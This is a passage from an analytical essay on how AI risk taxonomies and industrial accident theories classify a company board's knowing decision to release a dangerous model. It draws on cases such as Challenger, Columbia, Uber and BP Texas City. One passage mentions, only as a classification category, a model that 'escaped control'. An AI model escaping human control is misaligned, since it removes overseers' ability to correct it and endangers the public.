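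The board's decision partly fits all three. It is an accident if the model does something its developers didn't intend, but nobody at the company was careless with the tests, and the directors anticipated that something like this might happen. It could be misuse if the release was unethical, since the definition doesn't strictly require malice. But the usual remedies for misuse, such as changing a malicious person's motives or denying them access, make little sense for a board that means well and owns the model.

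The structural category looks more promising, because Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe pressures that lead even "well-intentioned and competent" decision-makers to take risks. But they say the structural perspective assumes that, in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk basically the same. They compare such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

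Whether that assumption holds for the board depends on what the rival would do after a refusal. The directors believe that approval would keep the rival's model off the market. If they are right, and the rival is certain to release an equally dangerous model after a refusal, the risk is 5% either way and the structural description is accurate. If the chance of that release is only 20%, refusal cuts the risk from 5% to 1%, and the board's choice matters a great deal. The directors believe that refusal would raise the risk to 9%, so by their own estimate one agent's behaviour makes a large difference, and the case doesn't satisfy the assumption.

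This makes "structure" a tempting label for leaders who misjudge their competitors. A board that wrongly thinks its rival will release an equally dangerous model will also think its own decision hardly matters. It could then blame a poor decision on its environment, citing the same mistaken forecast that led to the decision.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example has a similar difficulty. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car's vision system, which commentators had first blamed, detected the victim early enough for the car to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

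The structural perspective improves on the first explanation because it traces the crash from the software to the engineers and then to their incentives. But it includes the chief executive only as a source of pressure on other people. The threat of closure that the engineers worked under was his choice about how to run the company, and the structural perspective doesn't address whether he considered how it might affect safety.

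The researcher David Krueger objected to the division between accidents and misuse for a related reason. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he argued that "accident" makes a risk sound unpredictable when it was obvious and developers failed to take it seriously. In the discussion that followed, he added that "a known side-effect is not an accident". Seb Farquhar took him to mean that much of the danger lies in negligent but unintended harm, which falls between the two categories.

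Rohin Shah disagreed, arguing that people can call something an accident and still blame someone for it, as they blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. He thought "structural" was the term that suggested nobody in particular had done wrong. Krueger accepted that this was a good point, but worried that talk of accidents would lead people to think developers only needed to be more careful, when their incentives pushed them towards less caution. Everyday speech seems to support Shah's view that an accident can be somebody's fault. The Uber example also supports his view of "structural", since the word can draw attention away from the people who create the pressure.

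"Negligent" doesn't describe the board well either, because the directors read everything and ignored nothing. Another participant suggested "recklessness", which is closer because it usually means taking a known risk without good reason. Rob Bensinger objected that researchers who heard the term would think about their daily work, notice nothing that felt reckless and conclude that they had nothing to worry about. Directors who had spent hours discussing a 5% risk might well do the same.

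### Decisions as amplifiers

*The AI Risk Spectrum*, by Markov Grey and Charbel-Raphael Segerie, divides the causes of risk by who or what is primarily responsible. Misuse comes from humans who use AI to do harm, misalignment from AI systems whose goals conflict with human intentions, and systemic risk from the way AI interacts with society. Grey and Segerie place the developer's own decision in a separate group of "risk amplifiers", which make all the other risks more likely and more severe. The amplifiers include accidents, race dynamics, collective action problems, unpredictability and indifference.

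Grey and Segerie's account of indifference is more specific than Critch and Russell's. It describes companies that start with good intentions, learn that their product is harmful and continue anyway to protect revenue or market position. Their examples include Ford, which they say learned that a Pinto hit from behind would explode, but kept making the car because it had calculated that a recall would cost more than the lawsuits. They also cite Meta, which kept designing features it knew to be addictive while its internal research found that Instagram harmed teenagers' mental health.

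Like Ford, the hypothetical board made a calculation and proceeded, but Ford weighed lives against money, while the directors weighed the lives at risk from their model against the lives at risk from a rival's. Given that motive, their decision wasn't indifferent, and it wasn't an accident as Grey and Segerie define it, because they knew about the danger.

The remaining amplifiers don't determine how to classify the decision. "Race dynamics" describes the pressure on the board but not whether the board responded sensibly. An amplifier also increases a risk that has another cause, so a catalogue of causes would list the disaster as misuse if terrorists used the model and as misalignment if it escaped control.

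*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the *Challenger* disaster as an accident, alongside the loss of Mariner 1, and attributes it to a missing O-ring seal. Its description omits the managers' decision to overrule the engineers who had warned about the seals. A reader would conclude that NASA needed better checks on its components. That may be true, but better checks would not have helped managers who already had the warning.

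The proposed remedy for indifference is outside accountability that makes safety violations expensive, as in aviation and pharmaceuticals. This might have changed Ford's calculations, but it would have less effect on directors who sincerely think that refusing would lead to more deaths. Also, no company could compensate the victims of a catastrophe that killed millions.

### The same release with a different motive

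One way to test whether a scheme records a decision is to change the reason for the decision and see whether the classification changes. Suppose a second board has the same model and the same 5% estimate but no rival. Its directors approve the release because they expect a large profit, and they don't much care about the people they put at risk. The table gives the most likely classification for each board, assuming the same catastrophe follows.

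| Scheme | Sorting rule | Board that fears a worse rival | Board that wants the profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues, by cause | Entity, intent and timing | Human, unintentional, post-deployment | The same |
| Slattery and colleagues, by harm | Domain of harm | Depends on the catastrophe; possibly competitive dynamics or governance failure | Depends on the catastrophe; possibly governance failure |
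| Critch and Russell | Accountability | Worse than expected, with some strain | Willful indifference |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse, accident or structure | Structure, with accident or misuse as the last step | Accident or misuse |
| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Primary responsibility, plus amplifiers | Misuse or misalignment, amplified by a race | Misuse or misalignment, amplified by indifference |

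The deaths are the same whatever the directors wanted, so the classification by harm changes only if the coder gives priority to the rival. Critch and Russell's scheme distinguishes the boards most clearly because it depends on the creators' attitude as well as the result. In general, schemes that sort by responsibility record the directors' decision, which schemes that sort by outcome leave out.

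The pattern has exceptions. The MIT repository's causal classification records that a human was responsible, but it treats the two boards alike because neither expected the catastrophe in the ordinary sense. Grey and Segerie also sort by responsibility, but their main causes don't include a developer that releases a dangerous model without meaning harm, so the difference between the boards appears only among the amplifiers. To tell the two boards apart, a scheme has to allow for the developer's leaders being responsible and distinguish what they knew from what they wanted.

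Sorting by responsibility also requires more evidence. Anyone can see that a pathogen has killed people, but distinguishing fear of a rival from a desire for profit requires knowing why the directors voted as they did. After the disaster, the second board would have a strong incentive to invent a rival. Minutes and messages from before the release might show that it had done so, if the company had kept them and an investigator could obtain them.

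## How accident theories treat decisions made at the top

AI risk taxonomies borrowed the words "accident" and "safety culture" from the study of ferries, reactors and spacecraft, where theorists have traced disasters to senior managers for decades. The psychologist James Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, wrote that front-line operators are "rarely the principal instigators of system breakdown". He thought they usually provide the final trigger, after managers have already created the underlying weaknesses. This kind of theory can cover a board's decision to release a dangerous model, although it fits some bad decisions much better than others.

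### From the boardroom to the accident

Reason distinguishes active failures, which cause harm immediately, from latent failures, which may cause none for years. A pilot who pulls the wrong lever commits an active failure, while an executive who cuts the training budget commits a latent one, because the cut causes harm only when an untrained pilot faces an emergency. "Latent condition" is a better term, since even a sound decision can create a weakness.

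The path to an accident begins with senior executives, who set the organization's goals for production and safety and divide money, equipment, people and time between them. Line managers turn those choices into schedules, staffing, training and maintenance. These can leave workers tired, rushed or unaware of a hazard, which makes unsafe acts more likely. An unsafe act causes an accident if it gets past the defences, which usually also takes some unlucky local circumstance.

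The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987 after leaving the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. In Reason's account, the crew was too small and overworked, and managers were pressing it to meet a strict timetable for docking at Dover. The ship also sat nose-down in the water because of an unusually high tide and an unsuitable dock. Management's decisions made it more likely that the ship would sail with its doors open, even though no manager decided that it should.

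James Reason explains why executives tend to favour production when it conflicts with safety. Money spent on production has fairly certain results, while money spent on safety doesn't, at least in the short term. Executives also see good production figures quickly and enjoy reading them, whereas the main sign of a successful safety programme is an absence of bad news. They may blame a poor safety record on careless operators, then reassure themselves by listing the safety devices already installed.

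Reason's statistical evidence is weaker than his argument. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, found 387 root causes in 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984. Reason calculates that operators initiated only about 8% of the causes, and he attributes the majority to maintenance or to fallible decisions by managers. But the category closest to a senior decision, "policy problems", made up only 2% of the human performance problems, or about 1% of all root causes. His theory traces much larger categories, such as deficient procedures and lack of training, to decisions higher in the organization, but the figures don't show who made those decisions or how senior they were.

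The hypothetical board that accepts a 5% risk of catastrophe belongs at the start of Reason's path, but its decision can lead to catastrophe with little help from the later stages. The directors released something they knew could be catastrophic, rather than weakening a defence by underfunding it. The only thing still needed was a trigger, such as a criminal who worked out how to misuse what they had released.

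Reason's remedy fits the board less well. He considers some bad senior decisions inevitable even in the best-run organizations, and says the issue is "not so much how to prevent them" as how to detect and recover from their consequences. That is sensible advice about a staffing cut, which a company can reverse when near misses accumulate. But prevention matters more in the board's case, because no company can recover from a catastrophe that has killed millions of people.

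### From government down to the work

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish control engineer Jens Rasmussen extended the chain beyond the company. He described six levels: government, regulators and industry associations, the company, its management, its staff and the hazardous work itself. Instructions pass down through laws, regulations, company policies and plans, while information passes back up through accident analyses, incident reports and work logs. People at each level must interpret the instructions from above, and Rasmussen's diagram has the word "judgment" beside several of the levels.

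The levels change at different speeds. Rasmussen reports that American regulators typically needed six to ten years to write detailed rules, and by then the technology had changed. Legislators therefore turned to general duties, such as an employer's duty to keep the workplace free from recognized hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. General duties go out of date more slowly, but they leave more judgment to company leaders.

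Rasmussen's main idea is that work drifts toward danger. Staff look for easier ways to do a job and managers press for cheaper ones, and both bring the work closer to the boundary of safe operation. Backup defences hide the effect of any single violation, so nobody notices how near the boundary is. Safety culture campaigns counter this drift, but only while somebody keeps them going. Rasmussen had more hope for making the boundary visible to the people who work near it.

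His map of the Zeebrugge disaster includes a shipyard that added equipment to the ferry, staff who let too many passengers aboard, and managers who transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where it needed a different docking procedure. Each was trying to save money in one part of the business and couldn't see how all these decisions would combine.

Rasmussen also observes that people almost never follow rules to the letter. When civil servants do, it is a form of strike. After an accident, an investigator can therefore nearly always find somebody who broke a rule, and may stop looking for other causes. The compliance test partly guards against this mistake, because a violation counts only if following the rule would have changed the leaders' harmful decision.

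Drift is a poor description of the board's meeting, because the directors made one unfamiliar decision on one day, with the danger given to them as a number. Rasmussen was describing ordinary work, where he found it hard to isolate separate decisions because experienced people choose among familiar actions by habit.

He does consider leaders' values. His questions about decision-makers cover their objectives, information, competence and commitment ("Are priorities right?"). He also mentions "ethical accounting", a formal procedure for considering how a decision affects the values of everyone with a stake in it. But his example of right priorities is managers' willingness to pay for the upkeep of defences, which is a fairly easy case. He gives no standard for judging the priorities of directors who think a dangerous release will save lives.

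### What a controller needs

Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) explains more precisely how a decision can go wrong. It treats safety as a problem of control. Every hazardous system has constraints that it must not violate, such as a maximum temperature in a chemical reactor, and somebody has to enforce them. The people and institutions that do so make up the control structure, which extends from operators and machines through company management to regulators, courts and legislatures.

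Control can fail at any level if nobody is responsible for a constraint, managers give unsafe instructions, or subordinates ignore safe ones. It can also fail if the reports managers receive are inadequate or managers misread them.

A controller can be a thermostat, a pilot or a board of directors. It needs four things, which Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, sets out in a chapter on Leveson's work:

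- a goal, including the safety constraints it must enforce
- a means of affecting the system
- feedback that reveals the system's current state
- a model of how the system behaves, which for a human controller is a mental model

The directors' belief that approval will keep the rival's product off the market is part of their mental model. Leveson holds that accidents often happen because the controller's mental model doesn't match reality. If the directors' belief is false, her theory describes their strategic misjudgment well.

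The board also gets poor feedback. Its tests don't measure the 5% directly, and it has no reliable way to learn what the rival intends. Rasmussen noted that industries with rare but unacceptable accidents, such as nuclear power, can't learn their limits from past disasters. They rely instead on models that predict how an accident would unfold, and they check those models' assumptions while the plant runs. The directors have no comparable model behind their estimate.

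Finally, the board can stop its own company's release, but it can only hope to influence the rival's. A government could stop both, so if the rival is the greater danger, the missing control is probably a level above the board.

Dobbe also gives Leveson's four kinds of unsafe control. The examples here are invented.

| Kind of unsafe control | What the board might do |
|---|---|
| An unsafe action | Approve a release that it should have refused |
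| A missing action | Fail to order the model's withdrawal when serious misuse begins |
| An action at the wrong time | Demand stronger safeguards only after criminals have copied the model |
| An action that lasts too long or stops too soon | End close monitoring after one quiet month, when attackers need three to learn how to exploit the model |

The table classifies what the directors did but not why they did it. A board that feared a worse rival and a board that wanted a profit would both belong in the top row if the release was wrong. The controller's four requirements distinguish them better. The fearful board probably has a faulty model, while the board that wanted a profit has a faulty goal.

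### Whether the theory takes the goal as given

It seems that Leveson's theory can be used to correct leaders' beliefs but has to take their aims as given. Her 2026 description of a controller seems to support that reading. She writes that controllers use their model to choose actions that achieve their goals while satisfying the constraints, so the goals and constraints are already set when the controller chooses.

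The rest of her work shows that this reading is too strong. A board controls a company, and governments control the board. If a law forbids releases above a certain level of risk, an analyst can fault a board whose goal leads it to break that law. If no such law exists, the analyst can report a missing constraint at the level of government.

Leveson also criticizes leaders' priorities. She lists the "low priority placed on process safety versus short-term profits" among the causes of the Texas City refinery explosion. In her 2012 book she repeats one explanation of the financial crisis, that investment banks lost important controls on individual risk-taking when they went public and the risk passed to shareholders and others who had little control over the people taking it. That explanation is about whose interests counted as well as who had the wrong information.

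Dobbe finds a fault in the goal itself in the Netherlands' childcare benefits scandal. Officials used a system that classified people by risk, and the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many ran up large debts and had to sell their homes or vehicles. Dobbe writes that the system had no safeguards, which is a failure of the goal, and no model of how an accusation would affect a family. He argues that a model that included those effects would have let designers formulate a constraint against unjustified accusations.

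His remedy works if somebody overlooked the victims. It would help much less with the hypothetical company that correctly forecasts attacks on small hospitals and releases its hacking tool anyway. That company's model already includes the hospitals, but its leaders don't care enough about them to add a constraint.

The list of losses and the degree of protection against them mostly come from outside the theory. In her 2019 presentation, Leveson gives death, injury, property damage, pollution and mission failure as examples of losses. The list doesn't specify how many lives a company may risk for its mission. Her book refers to the level of safety "demanded by society today", which is a workable standard for airliners because the public has had decades to form a view. It is much less useful for frontier AI, where people disagree about whether the worst dangers are real.

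The lack of consent is especially hard to include in an accident theory. If the board releases its model and no catastrophe follows, there has been no loss, and so no accident by Leveson's definition, even though the directors exposed millions of people to a 5% risk of catastrophe without asking them.

Leveson might condemn the release on other grounds. She defines risk by how well the controls enforce the safety constraints, not by the probability of failure. The directors compared 5% with 9%, but she would presumably want to know which controls prevent the model from killing people, and who maintains them. If the directors replied that the rival's controls are worse, that would be a reason for the government to act, but it wouldn't make their own controls stronger.

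These theorists had a practical reason to say little about leaders' morals. Leveson wrote in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that the most effective accident models "will go beyond assigning blame" and help engineers learn about all the factors involved. An engineer can often redesign a system without deciding whether its managers were selfish or mistaken, but someone deciding whether those managers should keep their jobs needs to know which they were.

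### Normal accidents and executive failure

The sociologist Charles Perrow placed even less weight on individual decisions during an accident. He argued in 1984 that catastrophic failures, which he called normal accidents, are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Faults in a complex system interact in ways that nobody predicted, and tight coupling lets one fault cause another before anyone can intervene.

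Three Mile Island is the usual example. Barkett and colleagues describe how a relief valve stuck open and the instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings, so the operators acted on a mistaken understanding of the reactor's condition. Their training had prepared them for expected anomalies, but not for this combination.

If such accidents are inevitable, better decisions by operators won't prevent all of them. The more important decision is whether to build the system, and leaders make that decision. A board that accepted Perrow's argument about its own model would have to consider whether the model was worth building, given that it would eventually fail badly and more testing wouldn't solve the problem.

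Perrow's later category of executive failure moves the cause from the structure of the system to the people in charge. The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank seems to fit that category better than it fits a normal accident, which comes from an interaction that nobody could have foreseen. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, by Joshua Kroll and three colleagues, the bank had already found the danger through its own stress test, which showed that a rise in interest rates would threaten its bonds. The risk department responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss as rates rose, which set off a run that destroyed it.

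The board's catastrophe could belong in either category. If the model fails through an interaction that no test could have revealed, an engineer might reasonably call it a normal accident. But the directors had included unknown failures in their 5% risk estimate, so someone reviewing their vote could still call it an executive failure.

Other researchers were more optimistic about complex systems. Reason describes studies of air traffic control, an electricity company and two American aircraft carriers, which did dangerous work under time pressure with almost no catastrophic failures. When the work became intense, authority passed from the highest-ranking people to those with the relevant skill. A similar arrangement might give an AI board a better estimate than 5%. It wouldn't settle how large a risk the board should accept, because technical skill doesn't give anyone special authority over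 other people's lives.

### *Challenger* and the amoral calculator

In an emergency teleconference with NASA the night before *Challenger*'s launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor for the shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching because they feared that cold would make the rubber seals, called O-rings, fail. Managers overruled them, and the engineers' skill counted for less than the managers' rank.

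One possible explanation is that the managers were "amoral calculators", who violate a safety norm when they judge that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Ford's executives would fit this description if *The AI Risk Spectrum* is right about the Pinto.

Diane Vaughan explains the *Challenger* disaster as the normalization of deviance. As Barkett and colleagues summarize the history, engineers had openly recorded erosion of the O-rings for years, but each safe return seemed to confirm that the erosion was acceptable. The launch schedule had also slipped several times, and under pressure to keep to it, NASA gradually went from requiring evidence that a flight was safe to requiring the people urging caution to prove that it was unsafe. On the eve of the 1986 launch, the engineers were seriously worried but could not prove that the shuttle would fail.

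The two explanations differ on whether punishing the managers would help prevent another disaster. If they knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule, their employers can dismiss them, a court can punish them, and legislators can raise the penalties enough to deter others. If Vaughan is right, dismissals would accomplish little, because new managers with the same schedule, records and reporting lines would probably also sincerely believe that the launch was safe. Barkett and colleagues call the amoral calculator the "more comfortable explanation" because it attributes the disaster to bad people.

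However, a sincere belief can still be careless. Engineers who worked on the rockets had warned the managers about the cold. Earlier successes were weak evidence that this launch would be safe, because the temperature was below the range the boosters were designed for. Vaughan's account is a good defence against a charge of bad faith, but a much weaker one against strategic misjudgment.

The board that accepts a 5% risk fits neither description. It calculates, as an amoral calculator does, but it violates no existing norm. The directors also still see the danger, since they have just estimated it.

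Normalization could still explain how the directors came to find a 5% risk acceptable. Suppose they had accepted a 1% risk for an earlier model and 3% for the next, and each time treated the absence of disaster as a precedent. If the three risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the models causes a catastrophe is about 8.8%. The directors never voted on that combined risk, and some might have rejected it.

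### Two applications to AI companies

Barkett and colleagues draw four mechanisms from this literature and argue that all of them operate in AI development:

- **Production pressure** makes safety work look like an obstacle. In AI it comes from competition between companies and from rivalry between the United States and China.
- **False assurance from prior success** occurs when a model passes its evaluations and causes no visible trouble, and people treat this as proof that both the model and the evaluations are sound.
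- **Structural secrecy** is the loss of information through ordinary division of labour, as when a safety team's concern never reaches the executives who decide on a release.
- **Erosion of independent oversight** occurs when regulators come to trust the companies they are supposed to check. Boeing's employees did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf, and AI companies define and enforce their own safety policies.

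Structural secrecy can't explain the board's decision, because the directors had all the results. The other three factors might have distorted the directors' estimate of the risk or their willingness to accept it.

Barkett and colleagues' most important claim for judging leaders is still that full compliance can end in catastrophe. Of their three cases, Boeing supports this best, because each software change passed an assessment. Three Mile Island is less convincing. Barkett and colleagues themselves report that operators there had relied on informal workarounds for years, and that practice had drifted far from the written procedures.

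The *Challenger* launch went through NASA's approval process but took place outside the rockets' design temperatures. It was a procedural lapse if the standard was the original limit, and a misjudgment if the standard was the limit that had replaced it in practice. Normalization of deviance is this kind of replacement, so the test of whether managers complied can give two answers in the same case.

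All three cases ended in disaster, and none is compared with a similar organization that avoided one. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. This makes it more plausible that AI companies have them too. But if these dynamics are so common, finding them at an AI company doesn't by itself show that a catastrophe is likely.

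Barkett and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Engineers can measure the erosion of an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether an AI system's odd behaviour is a warning at all. AI companies are also more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were. When a company revises its safety policy, it may be drifting or learning. Barkett and colleagues propose comparing the dates of many revisions with events outside the company. Revisions that follow new safety findings would suggest learning, while those that follow a competitor's moves would suggest drift.

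Kroll and colleagues list six organizational hazards: the tendency to underestimate risk, incentives that reward growth, constant rush, hostility to bad news, the belief that safe components make a safe system, and the habit of passing responsibility down to operators and users. The list is a useful guide to what can go wrong inside an AI company, although some of its labels obscure who was responsible.

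Kroll and colleagues use Chernobyl to illustrate "permanent rush cultures". In their account, the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, demanded faster construction of nuclear plants to meet an urgent need for energy, and the industry then ignored hazards and design flaws. The rush began when national leaders decided how much they wanted electricity. "Culture" fairly describes what the engineers experienced, but a reader who saw only that label would try to change the engineers' habits.

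Passing responsibility down can also protect leaders. After the fatal Uber crash, prosecutors charged the self-driving car's safety driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed. Kroll and colleagues call the driver a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a larger system as the front of a car absorbs a collision. Less of the blame reached the engineers who had switched off the emergency brake and the executives whose plans worried them.

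Kroll and colleagues recommend generally assuming that the people who operate and manage a system act in good faith and judge as well as they can with the information they have. This assumption is sensible for an operator who misread a gauge. If investigators apply it to executives, they could miss those who knew better, and it wouldn't help them assess those who meant well but gave other people's interests too little weight. Kroll and colleagues are less trusting later in the paper, where they question the value of safety tests "if leadership routinely decides to ship products even if those tests fail".

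They would probably dislike the example of the board as well. They reject discussions of risk from hypothetical future AI because they think these distract from how harm arises in real systems. But their strongest proposal for controlling leaders applies to both kinds of risk.

In site reliability engineering, the practice of keeping large online services running, a company's leaders agree in advance on how much downtime they will tolerate. If the service exceeds that limit, delaying new features becomes acceptable, even if the delay has drawbacks. Leaders can usually override the limit, but the process deliberately makes this difficult and requires a review afterwards.

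An AI company's board could likewise set a maximum risk of catastrophe before it knew what a particular model would earn or what its rivals were planning. If it set the limit at 1% in January and accepted 5% in June, it would have to explain the change. But the directors might still set the limit too high or override it whenever a rival appeared. Kroll and colleagues expect a company to bind itself only where that serves its own interests, and think regulation or other outside pressure is needed where it does not.

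## What accident investigations record about senior decisions

Theories such as Reason's allow investigators to trace a disaster to decisions made in the boardroom, but few do. They describe pilots, drivers and operators in detail, and write much less about the people who set budgets and schedules. Researchers have measured this imbalance by sorting the causes listed in hundreds of accident reports.

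### Four tiers of causes

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) turns Reason's theory into a four-tier checklist. The US Navy and Marine Corps introduced it in 1997. *Human Error and Commercial Aviation Accidents* (Shappell, Detwiler and colleagues, 2006) applied it to 1,020 accidents on US airline and commuter flights from 1990 to 2002.

| Tier | What it covers | Most common category, with its share of accidents |
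|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Errors and violations by pilots and other operators | Skill-based errors, 56.5% |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | The crew's condition, teamwork and surroundings | Physical environment, such as weather, 58.0% |
| Unsafe supervision | Middle managers' failures to train, schedule or correct the crew | Inadequate supervision, 3.5% |
| Organizational influences | Senior management's effect on resources, climate and formal processes | Operational process, 4.9% |

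An accident can have several causes, so the shares overlap. The three organizational categories, which form the top tier, together cover at most 58 accidents, or 5.7%. Most of these involved missing or inadequate procedures and standards, or poor monitoring of flights.

Six flight instructors coded the accidents after about 16 hours of training. Two instructors independently classified each accident, and they agreed more than 85% of the time before settling their differences. Four of the study's researchers then checked the results and changed fewer than 5% of the causal factors.

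The agreement is good, but it covers only how the instructors classified causes that the National Transportation Safety Board, the official investigator, had already listed. The researchers told them not to add any, so two coders can agree perfectly about a report that omits management's part in an accident. Shappell and colleagues write that organizational influences often go "unnoticed or unreported by even the best-intentioned accident investigators". They also left out accidents that involved no error by aircrew or supervisors, so the sample could not include an accident caused only by a senior decision.

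One supervision category covers supervisors who know about a deficiency and let it continue without breaking any specific rule. The executives who overruled the risk officer in Hendrycks's story behaved similarly. The coders found no examples in 1,020 accidents over thirteen years of commercial flying. At least one supervisor in that time very likely tolerated a known problem that contributed to a crash, but investigators probably could rarely prove what a supervisor had known, or did not try to.

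HFACS also describes senior decisions as conditions in the organization, even though Shappell and colleagues introduce its top tier as the place for "fallible decisions of upper-level management". Its category for "decision errors", which covers conscious plans that prove wrong for the situation, is in the bottom tier and applies to operators. It has categories for violations by crews and supervisors, but none for violations by senior management. A coder records a pilot's misjudgment of the weather as a decision error, but would probably have to record a board's misjudgment of the risk of a release as a problem of operational process, a category that includes time pressure, incentives and risk management.

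Aviation may be an extreme case in how rarely its investigations record organizational problems. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2019), in *What do applications of systems thinking accident analysis methods tell us about accident causation?*, pooled 22 HFACS studies of 4,456 accidents in several industries. Skill-based errors appeared in 53.5% of the accidents and problems of organizational climate in 8.9%. The figure for climate differed by 19 percentage points between aviation and the other fields, and aviation's must be the lower one because the overall average is so low. Known problems that supervisors left uncorrected appeared in 5.6% of accidents, so investigators do sometimes find them.

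Some HFACS research has also found links between the tiers. Li and Harris (2006), in *Pilot error and its relationship with higher organizational levels*, studied 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force. They concluded that poor decisions at the upper levels of command directly affected supervision and, through it, pilots' performance. Their statistics measure how strongly the codes are associated across accidents. These associations fit Reason's theory but can't prove that one level caused the failures at the next.

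### From the front line to government

An AcciMap, a type of diagram that grew out of Rasmussen's work, shows an accident's causes at several levels, from government down to equipment and surroundings, with lines connecting related causes. It has no fixed list of categories, so an analyst can write that a minister cut an inspection budget without having to classify the decision as "climate" or "process".

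Analysts still find more contributing factors at the front line than in government. The 16 AcciMap studies that Hulme and colleagues could compare averaged 13.4 factors at the level of physical processes and people's actions, and 3.2 at the level of government. These counts don't measure importance, since one decision to abolish an inspectorate may matter more than a dozen mistakes by a crew.

The analyses behind these averages also differ widely. An analysis of a train derailment at Grayrigg in England found 31 factors at the level of people's actions and none at the level of government. An analysis of Australia's Black Saturday bushfires found 12 at the level of government. The Grayrigg analysis used a report by a specialist accident branch, while the bushfire analysis used the report of a royal commission, which usually has a much wider remit. Most AcciMaps rely on an official report,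 so they can include only the senior decisions that someone else has already uncovered.

*The big picture on accident causation* (Salmon, Hulme and colleagues, 2020) combined 23 AcciMap analyses and grouped their 5,587 contributing factors into 79 types. It found that some types of factor previously associated only with front-line operators were common at several levels. This is a reason to doubt schemes like HFACS that reserve "decision errors" for the bottom tier.

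Senior influences can make up a much larger share of recorded factors when investigators look for them from the start. In Britain's *Road Collision Investigation Project* (Stanton, 2022), investigators working with police forces learned to use AcciMaps and then studied 37 road collisions. About 60% of the factors they recorded were "blunt-end", such as legislation, budgets and standards, and 40% were "sharp-end", such as vehicle control and road conditions. In the aviation study, by contrast, organizational causes appeared in about one accident in twenty.

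The two figures measure different things, since one is a share of factors and the other a share of accidents. "Blunt-end" also covers much more than senior management, including public information campaigns. Even so, it seems unlikely that governments and companies have so much influence on road collisions and so little on air crashes.

### Methods and missing evidence

One explanation is that investigators find what their methods direct them to look for. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, examined eight investigation manuals and the theory of accidents behind each. They argue that the causes investigators find reflect the manual's assumptions, and that the organization then tries to fix those causes. A manual with detailed questions about training and equipment but none about the board's choices will lead to many recommendations about training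 and equipment.

Investigators must also decide where to stop tracing causes. HPOG's *Introduction to AcciMap*, a guide for the oil and gas industry, says that a causal chain could in theory extend back to the big bang. *What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg et al., 2010), a later interview study, found that many investigators stopped at causes for which a practical remedy was already available. A company can rewrite a checklist within a week, but an investigator it employs is unlikely to get its chief executive replaced.

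The other explanation is that evidence about senior decisions is harder to get. Hulme and colleagues suggest that the concentration on the front line may reflect the data available to analysts rather than how accidents happen. Stanton notes that sharp-end factors are often obvious, while definitive proof of higher-level influence is "far harder to ascertain". Airliners carry cockpit voice recorders, but no law requires companies to record their board meetings. Investigators also know which flight to study after a crash, whereas the decision that made the crash likely may have been one of hundreds that executives made over several years.

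Both explanations are probably right, but they call for different reforms. Training and better manuals would help investigators who never think to ask about the board, while those who ask and get no answer need legal powers to obtain documents and question executives. Stanton's project suggests that training can change what investigators record. It can't show that every blunt-end factor they listed contributed to a collision, partly because people tend to fill in an empty row on a form, such as one for "central government".

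### Four inquiries that reached senior leaders

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing seven astronauts. During launch, foam from the fuel tank had struck the left wing and damaged its heat protection. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers wanted the military to take images of the wing. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked who had formally required the images, found nobody who said they had, and ended the effort.

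The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) identified both this decision and the person who made it, but concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did, and that replacing individuals would not be enough. It also traced the disaster to earlier budget and schedule decisions by the White House, Congress and NASA headquarters, which had put the programme under strain.

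In this account, managers made a strategic misjudgment. They believed that foam could not seriously endanger the shuttle, and they turned down requests for images that might have shown otherwise. The compliance test gives an awkward result because the engineers had not gone through the official channel, and insisting on that procedure helped suppress a warning.

After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in March 2005, the company appointed a panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety culture and corporate oversight at its five American refineries. The panel's terms excluded what caused the explosion and who was to blame.

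The Baker Panel (2007) found that BP's leaders had paid too much attention to personal injuries, such as falls, and too little to the dangers of the refining process itself. It criticized the board's oversight and believed, with hindsight, that the refineries would probably have been safer if the chief executive, John Browne, had shown the same leadership on process safety as on climate change. This finding describes something Browne failed to do, but not a particular decision. The panel also lacked the information to determine whether BP had intentionally withheld money from safety. Knowing this would help to distinguish leaders who misunderstood the danger from leaders who understood it and preferred to save the money.

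The US Chemical Safety Board investigated the explosion itself. Its 2007 report described an instruction from BP's group leadership to cut fixed costs by 25% after a merger in the late 1990s, and a challenge to refineries to cut another 25% for 2005. Both inquiries found a poor safety culture at BP, but only the Board, whose remit included causes, connected it to specific budget decisions.

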